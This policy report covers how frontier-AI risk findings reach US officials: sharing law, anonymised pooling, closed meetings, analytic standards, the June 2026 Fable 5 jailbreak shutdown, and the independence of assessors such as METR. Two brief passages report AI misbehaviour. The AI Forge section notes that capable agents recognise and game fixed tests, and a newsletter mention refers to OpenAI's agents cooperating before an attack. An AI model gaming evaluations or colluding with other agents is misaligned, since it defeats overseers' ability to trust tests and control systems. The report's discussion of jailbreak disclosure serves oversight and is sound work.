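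The law lapsed temporarily in September 2025. A stopgap now keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long-term renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

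An institute should therefore not rely on this law alone for a pooling scheme. It could write its own confidentiality terms, and Wiley suggests contracts as a possible fallback for companies that work with the government. But a contract between an institute and a company cannot stop a regulator from investigating or a customer from suing.

Even if Congress renews the law, it covers only some findings about AI. A jailbreak that lets criminals write ransomware might count as a cyber threat indicator. A finding that a model gives good advice on growing a pathogen probably would not, because the danger is biological rather than a threat to a computer network.

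Export control law can make sharing such a finding even riskier. Hersman points out that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on weapons-related information, so the safest choice is to say nothing. US rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even if the employee works in California. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) asked Congress for clearer guidance on sharing under both antitrust and export control law. He runs the Frontier Model Forum, so his request suggests that its members' lawyers still have doubts.

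Companies also worry about who else will get the information. A lawyer at Jones Day told Global Finance that a company should assume that regulators, litigants and insurers could obtain whatever it shares. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. According to Hersman, in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and the safeguarded version, Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access on June 30, after 18 days, when it reached an agreement with the government. The episode may make companies more reluctant to volunteer new jailbreaks.

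### How well removing a name works

Suppose five companies contribute findings, and the institute tells officials that one unnamed developer found its model could take over a water plant's controls. An official who knows nothing else has a one-in-five chance of guessing the developer. But officials follow the published test results, and if those show that only two of the companies have a model that capable, the chance is one in two.

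The companies can guess better than that, because each knows whether the finding was its own. A rival therefore has four possible sources to consider instead of five. If only two companies have such a model, the one that did not make the finding knows that the other did.

Reporting a larger number can leave more possible combinations of companies, but it also makes each company more likely to be included. For example, "Three of the five developers found this" could refer to any of ten combinations, and each company has a 60% chance of being among the three. "All five" identifies every company, though they might not mind, because a fault they all share is less embarrassing for each of them.

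Averages can also reveal individual companies' scores. If only two companies contribute and the average is 40%, the company that scored 30% can work out that its rival scored 50%. Even in a bigger group, repeated reports can reveal one company's score. Suppose four companies' models solve an average of 30% of a set of biology tasks in January, and the average rises to 40% when a fifth company joins in February. If the first four scores have not changed, anyone who sees both averages can work out that the newcomer scored 5 × 40 − 4 × 30, or 80%.

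Antitrust officials dealt with a similar problem in health care, where from the 1990s until 2023 they had a safe harbour for hospitals that exchanged certain price and cost data. Among other conditions, a third party had to collect the data, at least five hospitals had to contribute to each figure, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. Frontier AI barely has enough companies to meet such a rule, and too few if the question concerns only the strongest models.

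To hide which company a finding came from, the institute could round its figures, delay its reports by a few months or refuse to report anything from fewer than three companies. It would also have to remove clues such as the name of an internal testing tool. But each of these steps makes the finding less useful. Officials who don't know the source cannot contact the company urgently, and cannot easily tell whether two reports describe the same incident or whether the company tends to exaggerate.

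Pooling therefore suits problems that several companies share, such as a new type of jailbreak or the toxin questions spread across three chatbots. It is much worse at hiding a danger that only one company has found, and officials may need to hear about that danger first. A company with such a finding would do better to report it to the government under its own name, with whatever legal protection its lawyers can arrange.

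### Gold Eagle and two proposed fusion centres

FSI called itself a clearinghouse in May. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form a narrower one for AI cybersecurity within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under section 2(d) of his order, printed in the Federal Register, the participants were to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm them, and decide which to repair first.

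The government launched this clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports. These go through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, an FFRDC. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI has helped find in ordinary software, whereas FSI wanted to pool findings about the AI models themselves. Anonymity also matters less for Gold Eagle, because the maker of a faulty program needs to know what the flaw is far more than who found it.

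Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts doubted Gold Eagle would see more than a small fraction of the flaws, since most researchers report directly to the software's maker. Katie Moussouris, a longtime specialist in reporting such flaws, warned that VINCE had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also asked why attackers would bother with a thousand separate projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". But she and others thought the clearinghouse could do real good by removing duplicate reports and telling people which fixes were urgent.

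Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center for information that Gold Eagle isn't meant to handle. Intelligence officers and AI companies would use this standing body to exchange secrets about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, beginning with biology. Companies would help govern the center. They would provide suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs. In return, they would get intelligence about what real groups are attempting, which they need to design good safeguards. Most company staff would see only "tear line" versions, which are summaries with the most secret parts removed.

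She wants firewalls to stop the government from using shared information to punish companies, but these would be hard to apply in an emergency. If a company reported that its public model could help make a pandemic virus, officials might order the model offline to protect people, and the company would lose as much revenue as if the order were a punishment. The firewall would need a written exception for urgent danger, and companies would want to know in advance who could invoke it.

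In a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino propose that existing agencies pool the findings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would become the "federal fusion point" for AI risk. CAISI would collect companies' reports and outside test results, and the intelligence office would combine them with classified information and send warnings to agencies and companies at whatever classification level each could handle. This would be quicker to set up than Hersman's centre, but companies would not help run it, and some might hesitate to share their problems with the office that oversees the country's spy agencies.

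| Design | Who runs it | What goes in | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Companies have shared since the 2025 agreement |
| FSI's pooling service | A nonprofit | Companies' findings about their models | In the May preview but not in later announcements |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Flaws in ordinary software | Launched in July 2026 |
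| Hersman's fusion center | Government and companies together | Secret intelligence and companies' findings, starting with biology | Proposal |
| Federal fusion point | The national intelligence office, with CAISI | Secret intelligence, companies' reports and outside tests | Proposal |

Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new ones, since people share more readily with those they already trust. He is probably right that this would be faster, though his own organisation runs one of those channels. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects more deeply to state-run clearinghouses, arguing that they invite groupthink and let officials see more of companies' private technology. It would leave disclosure to the industry under widely accepted norms. This approach works reasonably well for software flaws, where researchers have had decades to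 develop the norms. It is less promising for the toxin questions, because no single company would know that it had anything to disclose.

A nonprofit such as FSI is best suited to cases where the information is unclassified, several companies have the same problem, and they would rather not tell a government office directly. This gap is fairly small, and the Forum could fill much of it if its members agreed to include officials.

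### How to run a closed meeting

Much of what companies know never appears in their written findings. An engineer may suspect that a safeguard is failing long before she can prove it, and she will say so only if she trusts the people in the room. Institutes hold closed meetings partly to hear such suspicions.

The host first decides whom to invite. For a meeting on model theft, it should invite the staff who protect the models rather than each company's head of government relations. Inviting a second person from each company makes it harder to identify a speaker later. The host should also invite someone from outside the companies and government agencies, such as a university researcher, who can question any quick agreement.

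Guests need to know the rule on attribution before they accept an invitation. Under the Chatham House Rule, which many think tanks use, people may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it, who else was there or whom they work for. A stricter rule forbids repeating anything. The Chatham House Rule is usually better for a policy meeting because officials can act on what they learn. But a repeated remark, like a pooled finding, can still reveal its source. If only one guest came from a chipmaker, attributing a remark to "a chipmaker" identifies that guest.

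The agenda should list a few questions that officials actually face, and it should go out early enough for guests to ask their lawyers what they may say. When competitors attend, it should also list forbidden subjects, including prices, customers and unannounced launch dates, and a lawyer should be present to stop the conversation if it strays.

The host should keep a confidential record of the main points, disagreements and promises, without names, and a public record of the date, the subject, the organisations present and who paid. Within a few weeks, the host should ask everyone who made a promise whether they have kept it. Without a usable record, guests have to rely on memory, as companies did after the White House's August briefing on its AI framework.

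### When advisory committee law applies

An agency that wants group advice from outsiders may have to open the meetings to the public. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally applies when an agency sets up or controls a group that includes people from outside the government and asks it for collective advice. The group must have a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, normally let the public attend, and make its records available. Officials can close a session to protect classified information or trade secrets, but they have to give notice and a reason. Some bodies are exempt, including committees that advise the CIA.

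The law leaves considerable room for private meetings. The act probably doesn't apply if FSI chooses the subject and the guests, and officials attend to hear individual opinions. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover a bar association committee that the Justice Department regularly consulted about potential judges. The case for applying the act is much stronger if an agency picks the guests, sets the questions and asks for a joint recommendation, even if a nonprofit arranges the venue.

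For years the Department of Homeland Security avoided this problem with a council called CIPAC, which was exempt from the act and let officials talk privately with several companies at once. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025 and has since proposed a successor, ANCHOR. As of February 2026, companies had no confirmation that ANCHOR would offer the same legal protection, according to FDD (2026). Until they have that confirmation, an independent host may be more useful to both officials and companies.

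### The AI Forge workshop

In January 2026 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a workshop for eight leading frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's subsequent public report, *AI Forge*, describes the participants as "reaching consensus" on the hardest AI research problems for national security. The report also draws on the White House's AI plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan.

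The report sets out 15 problems in three fields: understanding how models reach decisions, controlling them, and making them withstand deliberate attack. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. One problem is predicting how AI agents will perform in real missions. The report says today's fixed tests can't credibly predict this, partly because capable agents can recognise and game them. Agreeing to that is awkward for a company that sells such agents, which suggests that the meeting produced more than publicity.

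The next stage is a standing forum in which companies, universities and officials will choose, fund and manage university research. DARPA announced in June that a nonprofit would run the forum and that it would launch in the summer (*AI Forge*, 2026). Nearly 130 universities and research teams responded to DARPA's request for information, but in late October the agency's programme page still described the forum as yet to be established and did not name the nonprofit.

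A forum like this gives officials candid technical advice and companies influence. DARPA tells companies that taking part will raise their standing in national security and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". That includes the methods that buyers may later use to decide whether those companies' products are safe. Companies should help, because they know how the models work. But if they steer the research towards tests that their models can pass, officials may never notice, especially if nobody recorded which ideas the companies opposed.

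Capture usually happens when officials hear the same well-informed people month after month and gradually come to see the problem as those people do, without bribery or even bad faith. DARPA reduced the risk by publishing the agreed problems, so that any researcher can criticise them. It could reduce it further by publishing the problems that the group rejected and the reasons, without naming anyone. DARPA does not list university researchers, who are supposed to do the work, among the groups that attended the January workshop. Inviting a few would have made the discussion only slightly less candid.

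The host of a closed meeting can keep who said what confidential and still disclose that the meeting took place. Keeping speakers' names confidential protects an engineer who admits that a safeguard is failing. Hiding the meeting itself mostly protects the host and the officials from questions about whom they listen to, and is seldom justified outside intelligence work.

### FSI's course for policymakers

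FSI's planned course with George Mason University's Schar School would also bring officials together with people who know AI, but for a week at a time. The preview described a certification for federal policymakers "on AI policy, not vendor tooling". A week is long enough to teach an official how to read a test result or question a wargame, and a congressional aide with those skills is harder for either side to mislead.

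A course can shape officials' opinions more than a meeting can, because students expect to learn from it rather than argue with it. If most of the guest speakers work for AI companies, students may mistake a company's view of the risks for the technical view. Lecturers from CAIS could have a similar effect in the other direction. FSI could publish the syllabus and the speakers' names and employers without inhibiting anyone in the classroom. It could also have students judge the same flawed test report on the first and last mornings, to see whether they had become better at finding the flaws.

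## Delivering findings to the people who decide

A cabinet secretary who has to act on a test result seldom reads the full report and more often gets a one-page memo, a short briefing or a phone call. Whoever prepares that summary has to state the test's limits along with the result, because the secretary cannot add them later.

US intelligence analysts follow rules for presenting findings set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies overhauled their standards after an October 2002 estimate in which they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and didn't explain why they were confident. The directive doesn't bind nonprofit institutes, but many of the officials they brief already know its vocabulary.

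The directive requires analysts to distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. "The model took over the test network three times" is information. "Criminals would try about 20 times" is an assumption. "Criminals would probably succeed" is a judgement, and it may change if the assumption is wrong.

Analysts also have to distinguish likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. Someone might estimate a 50% chance for both a coin toss and a coup, but with far more confidence about the coin. The directive bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers can easily confuse the two. For likelihood, analysts choose from two sets of terms:

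| Chance | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage followed the scale. The analyst proposes four broader bands, arguing that seven bands require too much precision. But four of the seven are already 15 to 25 percentage points wide, so the bigger problem is probably that readers see the probability term without its numerical range. An institute can fix this by printing the range beside the term.

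### Turning 3 successes in 20 into advice

In the earlier example, the Energy Department had to decide whether to warn power companies before a new model went on sale. Suppose that in the institute's test the model takes over a simulated power company's office network in 3 of 20 attempts. That is a rate of 15%, and a staff member who looked it up in the table might write:

> The model is very unlikely to take over a power company's network.

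This is misleading because the 15% applies to a single attempt. If an attempt costs $500, criminals with $10,000 can make 20, and their chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85^20, or about 96%.

The true rate could also be well above or below 15%. With 3 successes in 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2% to 37.9%, and at the bottom of that range the criminals' chance falls to about 48%. One way to allow for this is to treat every possible rate as equally plausible before the test. The chance that 20 more attempts would all fail is then (21 × 20 × 19 × 18) / (41 × 40 × 39 × 38), or about 6%. That leaves a 94% chance of success, which the directive calls "very likely". A better version is therefore:

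> Criminals who could afford 20 attempts would very likely (80–95%) take over a network like the one we tested, which had no security staff.

A second sentence should state how confident the assessors are: "We have low confidence that this applies to real power companies, because we tested one simulated network that nobody was defending." A headline such as "AI can take over the power grid" would overstate the finding, because the test involved an office network and not the equipment that controls electricity.

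The memo should then name the decision and give officials more than one option. They could let the sale go ahead with a routine advisory, give power companies the model two weeks early to look for weaknesses in their own systems, or ask the developer to wait. The low confidence favours early access, which takes little effort and is useful even if the testers are wrong. A delay would need stronger evidence, such as a second test against a defended network. The directive requires analysts to address opportunities for action without shaping their judgements to suit a policy, so the institute should state any preference separately from the finding.

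The memo should also report disagreements among the testers. One tester may believe that all three successes exploited a mistake in the simulation. If that tester is right, the real score is 0 out of 20, which is consistent with a true success rate of anything up to about 14%. An official who knows this can ask for the simulation to be fixed before deciding on a delay. The directive similarly requires that significant differences between agencies be brought to the reader's attention.

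### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models offline because of a jailbreak report that had reached a cabinet secretary about a day earlier. The models were Anthropic's Fable 5, released to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

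Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then got Fable to provide information that its safeguards should have blocked. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

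Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who gave another version of how this began, saying that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon wouldn't discuss it. In addition to Jassy's call, at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

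Accounts of June 12 differ too. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

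At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected that he had given no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

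The White House asked the NSA to examine Amazon's finding before the order, and the NSA concluded that users could get past the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Anthropic checked something different, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests.

Both checks could be right, because they tested different things. The NSA confirmed that the bypass worked, while Anthropic wrote that it had so far exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models. The comparisons Anthropic described involved only the flaws in Amazon's report, and the NSA's work is not public. Neither result shows whether the bypass would unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. To find out, testers would have to try it on hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't.

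Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the security specialist who later criticised Gold Eagle. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She concluded that it described ordinary defensive work and that the order was a mistake. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and knows the subject well, but Anthropic chose her, and she read the report without testing the model. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, but their support is weaker evidence about the finding because Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report.

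Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. By June 16 the talks had stalled. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the NSA had judged the company's first changes inadequate and prompted further fixes. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on July 1.

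By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first changes, although safeguards can be strong in general and still have one gap that worries the government. CAISI's own written findings would help resolve the discrepancy.

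It is not known whether a China-linked group accessed Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected this. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised it with the company. If the suspicion was well founded, the order looks much more reasonable, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models addresses only part of the concern. It is also unclear what the other five companies told officials, or what test the final repairs had to pass.

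Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding might have scored low on added ability but high on how easily someone could turn it into an attack, a difference that a single label such as "jailbreak" or "national security threat" would not show.

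### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Officials and companies handled a later finding much more calmly. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2, the NSA had already called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. These newer standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses.

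The companies brought their own move forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish their methods. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

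The joint statement follows several of Directive 203's rules. The companies separated their findings from their judgement that these posed no immediate threat to the public, and connected both to a decision that system owners can make. They did not say how soon the threat might become serious or how confident they were. Their advice to move immediately is consistent with "no immediate threat" because replacing cryptography across a large organisation takes years, and a spy can store encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical.

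This was an easier case than the one in June. The models were unreleased, so nobody had to take a product away from customers. The companies had months to consult officials, and a remedy already existed. Even before anyone found these weaknesses, organisations had good reason to adopt the new standards, so they could follow the advice without seeing the evidence. In June the government was asking one company to withdraw its best product, and the company had good reason to ask for proof.

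### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposed a formal process in July. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks a trusted evaluator, so officials act on claims that nobody has validated. It adds that the government also lacks clear legal power to act on an evaluator's findings, so officials use laws written for other purposes.

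He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency, with CAISI as its technical core. It would normally review a frontier model for 30 days before release, with third-party validation and written findings. If someone reported a credible and acute threat, the agency would follow a faster procedure:

1. It reviews the claim within 72 hours.
2. If the claim holds up, it issues a temporary order in proportion to the danger.
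3. Independent experts validate the finding.
4. The agency publishes or files a written determination within 30 days. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses.

The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and companies could go to court. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring. If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency could limit access and demand better logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous ability, it could restrict the model temporarily. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

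Seventy-two hours is very little time to test a frontier model. Rasser replies that the agency would already have results from its earlier review and would only have to check one specific claim. That is plausible if the agency has enough staff. CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites proposals for $100 million a year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with another plan, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI failed to finish a mandatory review in time. In both plans, a deadline meant to protect companies from delay could leave the public unprotected if the agency is understaffed.

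A more basic objection is that the companies could capture the agency, since it would depend on their knowledge and might gradually adopt their view. Rasser answers that the June shutdown was already capture. A company's private report to a cabinet secretary prompted it, officials settled it behind closed doors, and the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He would add staggered terms for the agency's leaders, conflict-of-interest rules, several competing evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

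His answer on capture is persuasive, but politicisation is harder to address. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that people who worry about AI and concentrated power have paid too little attention to how laws distribute public power. The June order rested on disputed legal authority, and an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued within 11 days. If Congress had clearly authorised emergency orders, a government that wanted to punish a company would have had a stronger legal position. Fixed terms protect an agency's leaders only if the president respects them or the courts enforce them, and in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several agencies despite such protections.

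Rasser's best protections against this are probably the written determination and the right to go to court, because they work even when the agency's leaders are loyal to the president. A judge could ask what the agency had tested and whether a milder order would have been enough. In June, nobody outside the government could ask the NSA those questions.

### Could a nonprofit assessor have changed the outcome?

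Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), an opinion piece published a week after the shutdown, complained that the country had "no neutral way to settle" the dispute. FSI, a nonprofit assessor, could not have filled that gap, because it was only ten days old on June 12 and had no known access to either model.

An established assessor would have needed access to both models before the launch, results from weaker models for comparison, Amazon's report, and permission from Amazon or Anthropic to discuss that report with officials. Rules agreed after the alarm would have come too late, since Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Rosen and O'Brien point out in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the June executive order gave independent evaluators no apparent role in the government's benchmarking, and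 that such evaluators have sometimes had too little time with models to reach firm conclusions.

Bessent and Lutnick would also have had to trust the assessor more than they trusted Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. If suspicion of Chinese access drove the decision, no test of the model could have settled whether the suspicion was correct, so the assessor would have needed staff with clearances and a reason for the government to show them the intelligence.

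Even with all this in place, a nonprofit probably would not have stopped the order. The government had its own technical experts, and the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. An assessor could not have forced officials to wait, though it might have persuaded them to allow another day or to ask for a patch first.

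Testing Amazon's bypass had a better chance of shortening the 18 days. While Anthropic and the government argued over repairs, an assessor could have tried the bypass on 30 hacking tasks that only Mythos 5 could do. If all 30 attempts had failed, that would have put the success rate on such tasks below about 10%. Even a few successes would have shown Anthropic that the danger went beyond the flaws in Amazon's report. Both sides could have agreed beforehand on the result needed to bring Fable back.

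## Staying independent of companies and government

An outside assessor could have helped in the Fable 5 dispute only if Anthropic and the administration had both believed its results. Each would have asked what hold the other had over the assessor. The word "nonprofit" doesn't answer that question, and it helps more to ask who controls six things:

1. Money: who pays for the institute, and how soon they could stop.
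2. Staff: who can choose, reject or dismiss the people doing the work, and who might employ them next.
3. Access: who decides which models, records and employees they can see.
4. Choice of questions: who decides what the institute examines and what it leaves alone.
5. Publication: who can block, cut or delay a report.
6. Future work: who decides whether there is another project.

No institute controls all six items. A company will always have some say over access to its own models, and a funder can always decline to renew a grant. This becomes a problem when one party controls enough of the items to stop an unwelcome finding, and a single item may be enough. For example, a company that has no control over the report but chooses which models the testers see can withhold the worst one, which leaves the report honest but of little use.

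Strength on one item therefore doesn't make up for weakness on another. Suppose an unwelcome finding has a 90% chance of surviving the pressure at each of the six points. If the pressures are independent, its chance of reaching the public intact is 0.9^6, or about 53%.

### FSI's ties to AI companies

The Frontier Security Institute (FSI) made the case for its independence in its May preview. It wrote that "objective findings are the product" and that it meant its work to outlast whichever administration was in power. It also argued that the people who sign its reports have reputations to protect. FSI promised companies "translation, not lobbying".

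Reputation gives assessors a good reason to be careful, since a retired destroyer captain who signs a bad assessment won't easily get the Pentagon to listen again. But FSI's leaders made their names in government, so their reputations protect officials from being misled better than they protect a company from unfair treatment, or the public from a report that is too lenient on a company.

FSI's funding is the strongest evidence for its claim to face "no commercial pressure". No AI company is known to pay FSI directly. CAIS funds FSI, and the OpenAI Foundation's 2024 grant to CAIS was only about 3% of CAIS's revenue that year.

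The planned work with Scale AI is harder to reconcile with the claim. The Frontier Security Institute (FSI) intended their joint testing framework for the Pentagon's buyers, and Scale also sells to the Pentagon. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work. Meta builds frontier models, so a framework for judging such models would come partly from a company nearly half owned by one of their developers. Meta's stake has no voting rights, and Scale may keep the two businesses well apart, but a rival whose model scored badly would bring up the stake. FSI could prepare for that by having people without ties to Scale or Meta choose the tasks and the pass marks.

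Two CAIS leaders have their own ties to xAI and Scale. Devin Kim, the president, was an engineer at Scale before becoming an early employee of xAI, where he led work on tools for training its Grok models. CAIS disclosed both jobs when it announced his appointment on June 2, 2026, but did not say whether he had kept any shares in xAI, which had become part of SpaceX that February. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director, became xAI's safety adviser when the company launched in July 2023 and an adviser to Scale in November 2024. He took a one-dollar salary from each, and no equity in xAI. CAIS quoted Hendrycks in the June announcement but did not mention either advisory role, so it would help if FSI published whether he still holds them.

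None of this shows bias, but some results would be hard to believe, such as an FSI comparison in which Grok beat Claude, especially as CAIS has campaigned against Anthropic. The usual remedy is recusal, which here would mean that Kim and Hendrycks see no drafts about xAI, Scale or those companies' competitors. Competitors are included because a company can benefit as much from criticism of a competitor as from praise of itself.

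There is some evidence, however, that CAIS is willing to publish news that a past donor and the administration would dislike. In August 2026, *AISN #79*, an issue of its newsletter, reported on how OpenAI's agents had cooperated before the attack on Hugging Face and on the White House's decision to keep its testing framework private (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Still, reporting events already in the press is an easier test of independence than publishing an original finding.

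The visible ties among the 14 fellows whom the Frontier Security Institute (FSI) named in July are to government and its suppliers, though some fellows may work for AI companies. Two fellows advise DARPA on commercial matters, Sara Harmouch runs H9 Defense, and Todd Helmus founded Meridian Influence Group. FSI claimed "editorial standards" in its preview but did not set them out. The Institute for Security and Technology has a public *Intellectual Independence Policy* that covers employees, adjunct advisers and advisory committee members.

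AI companies currently have little influence over FSI on access, publication or future work, partly because FSI isn't known to have received anything from them. The first company to let FSI test an unreleased model will gain some influence over FSI, and the terms of that agreement will show more about FSI's independence than its website can.

### What METR accepted at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has had deeper access to the companies than any other outside assessor. Donations pay for its work, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It therefore doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses. However, METR acknowledges that they have given it access and tokens, which amounts to free use of their models.

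In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team of six METR staff access like an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Among other things, Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

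Three weeks later METR published two reports that show how this works in practice. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic.

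The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

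EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) described Anthropic's power to withhold information as covering "certain sensitive findings", but for the November reports it covered anything non-public. Anthropic may well have used this power in good faith, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would interest every competitor. Readers now have to take METR's word for its conclusions instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. But METR reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. A second assessor with the same access would help more than a longer report from METR.

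### What OpenAI's four assessors accepted

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of these organizations published their terms in some detail, so their arrangements can be compared with METR's work at Anthropic.

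| Assessment | Size | What the company can do | What the assessor can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site | Redact non-public information, but not veto conclusions | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
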